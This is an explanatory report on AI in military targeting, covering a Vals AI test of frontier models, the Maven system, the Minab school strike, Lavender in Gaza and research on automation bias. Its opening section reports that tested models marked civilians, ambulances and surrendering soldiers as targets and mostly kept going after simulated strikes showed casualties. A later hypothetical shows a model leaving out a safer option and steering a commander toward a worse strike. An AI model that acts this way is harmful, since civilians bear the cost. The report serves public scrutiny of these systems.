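*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested whether general-purpose models would help identify targets. The researchers built a three-dimensional scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in it and asked models to mark targets in pictures from attack, bomber and observation drones. The study covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

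The models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. In a second exercise, they reported whether people were visible in a series of drone pictures. When they reported people, a simulated strike followed and they were shown the results. Most continued the task after the results showed casualties. A third exercise used real satellite images of Minab, the Iranian town where an American strike hit a school in February 2026, and many models marked the school. The models rarely refused, and their safeguards were unreliable. Anthropic said the tested uses broke its rules and that it was developing further safeguards, while OpenAI said it was working on changes to its models.

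The Vals AI study does not provide an error rate for weapons. Vals AI says it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict, and it did not ask the models to decide whether to strike. Most of its drone pictures were artificial. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that, under the study's standard instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses and GPT-6 Astra in 6%. These figures mainly measure the models' willingness to take part, because a response that marked only a tank would count towards them and a refusal would not.

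Drones carry small recognition models rather than general-purpose ones like these. EconoTimes reports that Vals considered general-purpose models impractical for live targeting because they respond too slowly and need too much computing power. Vals was more concerned that people could use them to label footage for training smaller systems, which might then inherit their mistakes.

### What neither army publishes

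Neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes how often its AI-guided drones strike the wrong target. They also don't release the figures outsiders would need to calculate this: how many drones they launched, how many locked on, what each one hit and what that object later turned out to be. Ukraine must have some of this information, because its units earn points for confirmed strikes. But a unit has little reason to submit a video of a mistaken strike, such as one on a farmer's lorry. If jamming cuts the video before impact and no other drone is filming, the unit may not know what it hit.

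An absence of reported deaths is also poor evidence of accuracy. Meduza wrote in August 2026 that there had been no reports of deaths from Ukraine's tests of self-targeting drones in Crimea. The drones may have made no fatal mistakes, or nobody may have been able to investigate in occupied territory.

Independent testing has not established how often AI-guided drones hit the right target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it and that "the battlefield has become a testing ground". Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) calls for testing the systems under the conditions in which people use them. Counts of civilian casualties can help. For example, Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) found no evidence that early American targeting AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. But such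 counts cannot by themselves distinguish errors by target-recognition software from bad intelligence or a commander's decision.

A small sample of strikes would also leave the error rate uncertain. If reviewers examined 100 randomly chosen strikes and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If an army used the drone for 100 strikes a day, that could mean up to about three mistaken strikes a day on average.

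## How do commanders use AI to select targets and plan operations?

At a headquarters, AI helps staff officers decide what to attack, with which weapon and in what order, and increasingly it also helps them write the plans. The process may start with image-recognition software much like a drone's, but several other programs and several people handle the result before anyone fires.

### From sensor to strike

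Suppose a satellite photographs a rocket launcher half hidden in an orchard. The table follows the launcher through a typical decision-support system.

| Step | What happens | Main kind of software |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Satellites, drones and radio receivers send in images and signals | Ordinary software |
| Fuse | One map shows the photograph, radio signals from the same orchard and the positions of friendly troops | Database software |
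| Detect | A program draws a box around the launcher and labels it | Vision model |
| Nominate and rank | An analyst confirms the label and adds the launcher to a target list, which the program sorts by priority | Database software with ranking rules |
| Match a weapon | The program lists the units that could hit the launcher and how soon | Scheduling and ranking software |
| Draft courses of action | The program writes up alternatives, such as striking now or following the launcher to its depot | Language model |
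| Assess | New images show the damage, and a program helps to summarise it | Vision model, sometimes a language model |

The best-documented system of this kind is the American military's Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a yellow box appears around a possible target in live video. The operator selects it, compares the available aircraft or guns by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. In 2024, the version used by Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

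Much of the time saved comes from the database work, which hardly needs AI. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, halving assembly time would give them about 17 times as long for analysis. Vision models help with a different problem, that there are far more images than people can look at. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures.

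The database can also cause mistakes if it is out of date. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), describes how American air planners have kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different headquarters. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list, another may still have it down as a target. A shared database largely prevents that mistake, which is one of the better arguments that these systems can protect civilians. However, a wrong entry in a shared database reaches everyone at once.

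### Project Maven, from drone video to the Iran war

After the attacks of 2001, American analysts kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drew the links between people in PowerPoint. In 2011 Cukor helped bring Palantir's software to Afghanistan. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, the software combined records and showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

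AI came later, in 2017, when the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, set up Project Maven and put Cukor in charge. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts at the time were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. Maven's engineers trained vision models to alert the analysts to anything of interest. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

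The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps turned this video tool into a targeting system. Its first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well. The corps kept trying in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, and engineers from at least 21 companies revised the software every 90 days. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers once noticed a recognition program getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

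The system then spread quickly. A five-year contract in May 2024 opened it to thousands of users at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. Every regional command already used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Stanley said it had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

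Maven's largest known use is in the American war with Iran, which began in February 2026. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. These figures do not show how many of the targets the software found or how many were correct. Stanley also told Congress that the system had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", and elsewhere in the same statement that coordinating targets in the region now took hours instead of weeks. He may have meant different parts of the process, but he did not explain in the statement how either change was measured.

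### What did the 20-person comparison measure?

The most quoted evidence for Maven comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many soldiers consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in American history.

"Performance" here seems to mean efficiency, which is how the corps's commander judged the project. Probasco does not publish the underlying measurements or give figures for how often either cell chose a wrong target or harmed civilians. The settings were also very different, because the 2003 cell worked in a real war, while Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets with no civilians nearby.

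The two headcounts may also not cover the same jobs. The 20 are people in the cell, so the figure presumably leaves out the companies' engineers and the satellite operators. Finally, the corps was mainly directing artillery and missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope for similar savings in planning air strikes, but call that process significantly more complex.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that software greatly reduces the work of moving a target through the process, but it is not evidence that 20 people with Maven make as few mistakes as 2,000 without it.

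Army leaders want units to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided the decisions among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to recheck an image, but not to find out who lives in the next building.

General Cogbill, a senior officer in the corps, said in 2024 that the corps tested Maven's algorithms every 90 days, with people standing over the analysts as the program identified objects. He gave the system a "C", according to the military communications association AFCEA. Maven has changed a lot since then, so his grade is a poor guide to the current version.

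### What do language models add?

Language models let officers query Maven in ordinary English. A former technology chief of the programme said the models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time, interpret an enemy's intentions and help develop courses of action. An anonymous official said they increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. CSIS takes these figures from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and does not describe a test behind them.

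Maven used Anthropic's Claude until a contract dispute led the Pentagon to replace it. All the Maven work had moved to other models by September 2026, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The official in charge said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an interest in the switch going well, and users liking a model doesn't show that its plans are sound. Tests of Claude are also weak evidence about the new models, which may make different mistakes.

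Far more people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general-purpose models, which handles unclassified work. It had over 1.2 million users by May 2026 and about 60,000 agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Stanley said that some agents give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Officials who use the platform have mixed views. One told Vincent that staff must run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private subscription.

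Thunderforge is a smaller project that focuses on war plans. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to build a prototype for the commands in the Pacific and Europe, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). DefenseScoop (2025) adds that Thunderforge combines Scale's agents with a Microsoft language model and software from Anduril. Several agents criticise a plan from the viewpoints of different parts of the armed forces and look for weaknesses the planners missed. The Pacific command tried parts of the system in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was still at an early stage, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.

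By October 2026 both commands were using it. Scale AI's advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, promises 36% less planning time. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, reports a narrower finding by an unnamed research organisation, that teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work at least as good. Mission analysis is the early stage at which a staff works out what its orders require. If it takes a third of the total planning time, cutting it by 36% shortens the whole by only 12%. The control groups make this better evidence than an official's impression, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it without knowing the size of the groups or how the testers judged quality.

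However, an article in Military Strategy Magazine, drawing on experiments at the US Army War College, argues that language models may not yet suit planning at the level of a campaign or a whole war. It distinguishes the science of planning from the art. Calculating how much fuel a division needs is science, and a program can do it well, while judging whether an enemy will give up a city is art.

Armed forces also use language models in wargames. A few classes at the War College used them in the 2026 academic year to work out the results of students' moves, and War Room (2026), the college's journal, reported that this let students concentrate on their plans instead of the rules. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame in November 2025, according to its *From Strategy to Code* (2025). Scale AI, which sells such tools, acknowledges that AI plays a very small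 part in American wargaming and that there is too little comparative evidence to guide its adoption.

Other countries have comparable projects. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations. This shows interest in such tools but does not establish that Chinese commanders use them to plan operations. Israel has used the Gospel and Lavender systems to process intelligence for targeting in Gaza. NATO has adopted a version of Maven.

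### Asking for three courses of action

Suppose an enemy brigade depends on one bridge for its ammunition. At six in the morning a commander tells the staff to cut the supply within 48 hours. A planner gives a language model the intelligence reports and a list of available forces, and asks for three courses of action and a recommendation. The model produces this:

| Course of action | Time until it takes effect | Forces needed | Expected cut in supplies |
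|---|---|---|---|
| A. Bomb the bridge at noon | 6 hours | 8 aircraft | 90% |
| B. Shell the depot across the river | 4 hours | 1 rocket battery | 50% |
| C. Attack the convoys with drones | 24 hours | 40 drones | 60% |

The model recommends A, which looks sensible because it is nearly as fast as B and cuts off far more of the supplies. The commander compares all three options, asks some questions and approves A.

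But the staff could also have bombed the bridge at three the next morning, when it would have been almost empty of the refugees who cross it all day. That would have needed the same eight aircraft, had the same effect and met the deadline with more than a day to spare. The model left this option out, perhaps because the planner stressed speed or because nobody had loaded the report about the refugees. It also left out any option that didn't involve an attack, such as pulling back the troops the brigade threatens.

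A human commander approved the strike and might well have rejected a bad recommendation, but could not choose a night attack that nobody had proposed. The two weaker alternatives also made option A look better than it was. The commander would probably still have chosen A if the model had listed the three options without recommending one.

The 90% figure is also doubtful because it depends on how quickly the enemy finds boats. CSET warns that combat data is scarce and that commanders' information about enemy forces is often skewed, so a model has little to base such a figure on.

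Human staffs also leave out options, and sometimes add two weak ones to make their favourite look better. But a commander can ask an officer why nobody suggested a night attack, and the officer may remember the reason, whereas a language model may make up a plausible one. If many headquarters use the same model, they may all miss the same kinds of option. One remedy is for a second team to write its own option before seeing the draft. Thunderforge's critic agents might also flag the problem if someone gives them the report about the refugees.

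### Can checking keep up with nomination?

Commanders have good reason to want speed, since a target such as a mobile launcher may leave within minutes. Planned air strikes are slow because each one needs aircraft, crews, weapons, tankers and radio frequencies. The target list closes 36 hours before the day of the attack, and adding a target after that can disrupt the whole schedule. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that algorithms like those parcel companies use could cut one stage of planning, assigning aircraft to missions, from 12–18 hours to a few. They don't expect AI to reliably choose the right weapon for each target, which they think still takes experienced people.

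CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* adds that large headquarters are vulnerable because China plans to disrupt American command networks with missiles, jamming and cyberattacks. A small staff with good software could make decisions in minutes instead of days.

The main objection is that software speeds up nominating targets much more than checking them. Suppose a system nominates 60 targets an hour, and five analysts each take ten minutes to check one. They can check 30 an hour, so after an eight-hour shift 240 targets are still waiting. The headquarters can let them wait, find five more analysts or cut each check to five minutes, which is the easiest choice under pressure.

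The 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran average about 342 a day. If 20 people worked 12-hour shifts and did nothing else, they could give each target an average of 42 minutes of one person's time. On the first day, with 1,000 targets, they would have had 14 minutes for each. The actual staff was probably much larger, and planners had probably checked many of the first day's targets before the war, although such checks can go out of date. Careful review may therefore have been possible, but a headquarters that shrank to 20 people could keep up that pace only by reviewing most targets fairly briefly.

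Whether AI improves planning depends largely on how staffs use the time it saves. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but offers no error rates to support this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco agree that officers could use the time to review plans and explore alternatives. They also warn that leaders may cut people and time instead, and that officers may stop checking information because they assume the system has already checked it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested, and that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its offices for testing weapons and assessing harm to civilians. Training is also short. The U.S. Army reports in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* that it was developing a standard eight-hour Maven course for operators in 2026.

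Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that image classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence. Staff who compromised by carefully checking only the targets the software is unsure about would miss those errors. This approach works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes.

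## What has gone wrong in AI-assisted targeting?

Most of the public record concerns the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, and Israel's use of the Lavender and Gospel systems to propose targets in Gaza. In both cases, the software provided decision support and people made the final decision to attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from AI.

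The causes of targeting failures fall into four groups. Data errors are wrong or outdated facts in the records, and model errors are wrong conclusions that software draws from those records. Human review failures occur when people approve a target they should have rejected. Policy causes are leaders' choices, such as how many targets they demand and how many civilian deaths they accept.

### The strike on the Minab school

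The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

American records were out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target, and Just Security traces that label to the years when the building was part of the base. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

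The missiles hit between 10:30 and 11:30 on a school day, the first morning of the war. According to a United Nations fact-finding mission, summarised in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the first missile hit the lower floor of the school. Shortly afterwards, the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base.

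On 7 March President Trump told reporters, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking beside the school, and ProPublica notes that only the United States was known to have Tomahawks in this war. Within days a preliminary military inquiry also pointed to American forces, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In September the American government had still not formally accepted responsibility.

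The death toll is less certain. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Minab's prosecutor gave 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Some earlier figures were higher. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put the toll at 165 or more, and The Intercept at 175 or more. Iranian state media gave 168, most of them children, according to an Associated Press story in The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The UN mission's count is probably the best, because the mission had months to check it and a local official with no reason to understate the deaths gave a similar figure.

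### What the UN mission concluded

The mission found that the school building was "the intended point of impact", so the missiles had not strayed from the naval base. The strike could nevertheless have been a mistake if the people who chose the aim point believed the building was still military.

According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission nevertheless concluded that the failure went beyond negligence, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, and no evidence that anyone used the school for military purposes. Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school intentionally, but an attack can be reckless without being intentional.

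Ynetnews, which carried a Reuters report, adds that American forces had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. The other accounts instead describe an old label on a building. If the Ynetnews account is right, updating the label might not have prevented the attack.

The mission had little access to American evidence, as Washington did not answer its requests for information and meetings.

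### What the Pentagon's investigators reportedly found

The most detailed account of the strike's causes comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation. Its headline mentions only AI, but the findings also included old intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts as causes.

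Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to dismantle most of the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths. The teams' staff fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team was cut from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school site. The Intercept (2026) separately reported that the Pentagon's main centre for civilian protection shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, scrapped a database of civilian harm and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

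Meanwhile, American forces were preparing to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. Staff used Maven to draw up proposed target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. They said that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was out of date. If so, some of the problem was known before the war, and a better warning system would not have helped much unless commanders heeded it.

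An independent general submitted findings to Central Command in April, but the command restricted access to the interviews, even for commanders still launching strikes on Iran. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by 23 October, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

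### Did Maven choose the school?

Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the site as one of the first day's targets, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack or carried it out. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. That is very likely, given how Maven works, but the published accounts do not identify who approved the strike or what that person saw on the screen.

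Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, had reached a different conclusion in March. Former officials told him that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets the military had built up over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

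These accounts may both be true, since people could have put the compound on the old list and Maven could then have recommended it from that list for the first day. Bloomberg's sources are better evidence about Maven's role because they were involved in the review, whereas Albergotti's described how the military usually chooses targets. In both accounts, the original mistake was in records that people maintained.

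The known weaknesses of Maven's image recognition are therefore mostly irrelevant to the strike, and none of the accounts suggests that Maven mistook an image of the school for a barracks. In older Pentagon data, published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts.

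### Would the strike have happened without AI?

Human reviewers may well have missed the false label, which was years older than the war. They normally check targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but Albergotti's sources thought that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt this target unless they compared new images with old ones.

But without Maven, Central Command might not have been able to prepare 1,000 targets for a single day. With a shorter list, it might have left the compound for later or had more time to examine it. The extra time would have helped only if people had looked beyond the database entry, which did not show the school.

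A useful check would have taken little time. If an analyst needs five minutes to compare an old satellite image with a recent one, 1,000 targets take about 83 hours, or roughly one working day for ten analysts. The military had years to do this for fixed targets. It could also have used AI, which can compare images or search public records much faster than people can. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

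### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The command has also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

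The new checks address the kind of error that reportedly led to the Minab strike, since a comparison with public maps might well have flagged the school. They work less well when every source repeats the same mistake or when a site has changed too recently for any source to show it. If the information on ten of 1,000 targets is out of date and the software catches nine, the tenth would go forward looking safer than before because it had passed a check.

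Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency is behind schedule in moving from its old target database to a newer one. If Maven flags a school but nobody corrects the database record, another headquarters may later find the same false label.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings to attack, and its Lavender system proposes people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day. There is no comparable public figure for how many of the Gospel's targets were wrong.

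Most of what is known about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known militants, and sharing a WhatsApp group with one could raise a person's score. In the first weeks of the war, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

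Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90% had links to Hamas, which gives the error rate of about 10%. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers said the people wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had taken over a militant's old phone. The error rate could have changed after the check, because officers sometimes lowered the score needed to mark someone when commanders wanted more targets.

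The 10% figure is not the share of people killed who were civilians, because it excludes bystanders and because a link to Hamas does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker marked by mistake.

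The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. This account is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, reported by the Guardian, in which an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to identify new members of armed groups. The lecture supports the claim that such a tool existed, but not the claim about 20-second reviews, which rests on testimony from anonymous officers.

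### What later evidence from Gaza adds

In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an Israeli military order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike on ordinary fighters. The newspaper also found that the military used up its pre-war target list within days, often used a crude statistical model to estimate how many civilians were in a building, and sometimes struck hours after last locating the target. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said it had acted lawfully.

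This limit could matter far more than Lavender's error rate. In ten strikes on supposed junior militants, a 10% error rate means one wrongly chosen target on average. A limit of 20 civilians per strike would permit up to 200 other deaths, even if all ten targets were genuine. The actual number would usually have been lower, but the targets' families would still have been at risk.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. At the time, Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The named fighters were about 17% of the dead, though the database would have missed fighters Israel had not identified. The Israeli military disputed the figures. The figures suggest that civilian deaths were very common, but they cover every kind of attack,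 so they cannot be used to work out how many deaths resulted from Lavender.

Without AI, Israel would almost certainly still have bombed Gaza heavily, under rules that accepted many civilian deaths. But identifying tens of thousands of junior militants by hand would have taken far longer, so Lavender probably increased the number of individuals attacked at home. Without it, officers might also have chosen targets by even looser criteria, such as living on a particular street.

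### Which failures mattered most?

The table sorts the reported causes of both cases.

| | Minab | Lavender in Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | A school still labelled as a military site | Phones that had changed hands; shared names |
| **Model** | No known recognition error; Maven did not flag the old label | About one in ten people wrongly marked |
| **Human review** | No check that revealed the school; warnings reportedly ignored | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm the target's sex |
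| **Policy** | More than 1,000 targets in a day; few civilian-harm specialists | Up to 20 civilian deaths allowed per ordinary fighter |

A correct label would probably have prevented the strike on the school at Minab. Military experts told Albergotti that the building would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. More staff might also have prevented the strike, but only if they had checked sources outside the database.

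In Gaza, correcting the data or the model would have spared many of the people wrongly marked as targets, and a longer review might have spared others. Whether bystanders were killed depended mostly on policy. A stricter limit on civilian deaths would have ruled out many attacks on family homes, regardless of how the army had found the target.

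## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

The people who approved the targets in Minab and Gaza could have rejected them, but people can only reject mistakes they notice. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a missile warning to be false, but one success doesn't show how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Psychologists have tried to measure that since the 1990s, mostly by studying civilians. Much of the military evidence comes from accidents.

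### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias can make people follow a machine's wrong advice or miss what it doesn't flag. Suppose an officer supervises software that searches drone video for rocket launchers. The software labels a grain lorry as a launcher, and the officer approves the strike although the picture shows a lorry. Psychologists call this an error of commission. In another video, the software finds a real launcher but doesn't flag the school bus beside it, and the officer misses the bus because he doesn't check the rest of the picture. This is an error of omission. Staff may have made an error of omission before the Minab strike if, as reported, they expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

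People can also reject good advice from software, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. If the software correctly labels a vehicle as an ambulance and the officer decides it is a launcher, the human check causes the mistaken strike. Telling officers to distrust the software could therefore replace one kind of error with another.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment on automation bias in a simulated flight. Some volunteers had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. They did worse at monitoring than volunteers without it. They missed events the computer did not report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

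In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this kind of research and concluded that people tend to stop checking a machine when other tasks compete for their attention. They found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. They also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent this bias, though more recent evidence puts that in some doubt.

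### The aircraft experiment in nine countries

Earlier experiments were mostly small and American, and few concerned military tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could change their minds. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. In one of the nine conditions,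 participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

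The differences are fairly small, and few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. The experiment also compared different people, so it doesn't show that teaching someone about AI would change their behaviour in the same way.

Participants who were better at the task were also less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by 1.7.

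But changing an answer is not always a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so it often made sense to listen to a well-tested adviser. These percentages measure how much people relied on advice, not how many of the machine's errors they missed.

### Do future officers do better?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. According to the paper, the results are the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population.

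The researchers measured mistakes in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include the roughly half of rounds in which the advice was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

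Military training may explain the difference, but the researchers acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar. They also volunteered for it, and may have differed from other young people before they entered the academy.

The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. With 702 people each playing five easy rounds, and AI advice in four-ninths of rounds, about 1,560 easy rounds should include advice. The study's count of 1,592 is close to that total, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers say their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from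 confidence in one's first answer.

Neither experiment closely resembles work at a headquarters. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer using Maven sees the software's box around a possible target from the start, which may make it harder to form an independent opinion. But an officer who knows lives are at stake may look more carefully than a student doing a 12-minute survey. The experiments also did not test errors of omission.

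### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot had misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the invasion, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned in 1992 about relying on Patriot's automatic mode.

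The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Even a very low rate of misclassification could therefore lead to a friendly aircraft being shot down. The electronic equipment that identifies friendly aircraft also worked very poorly, and Patriot crews received little information from other radars.

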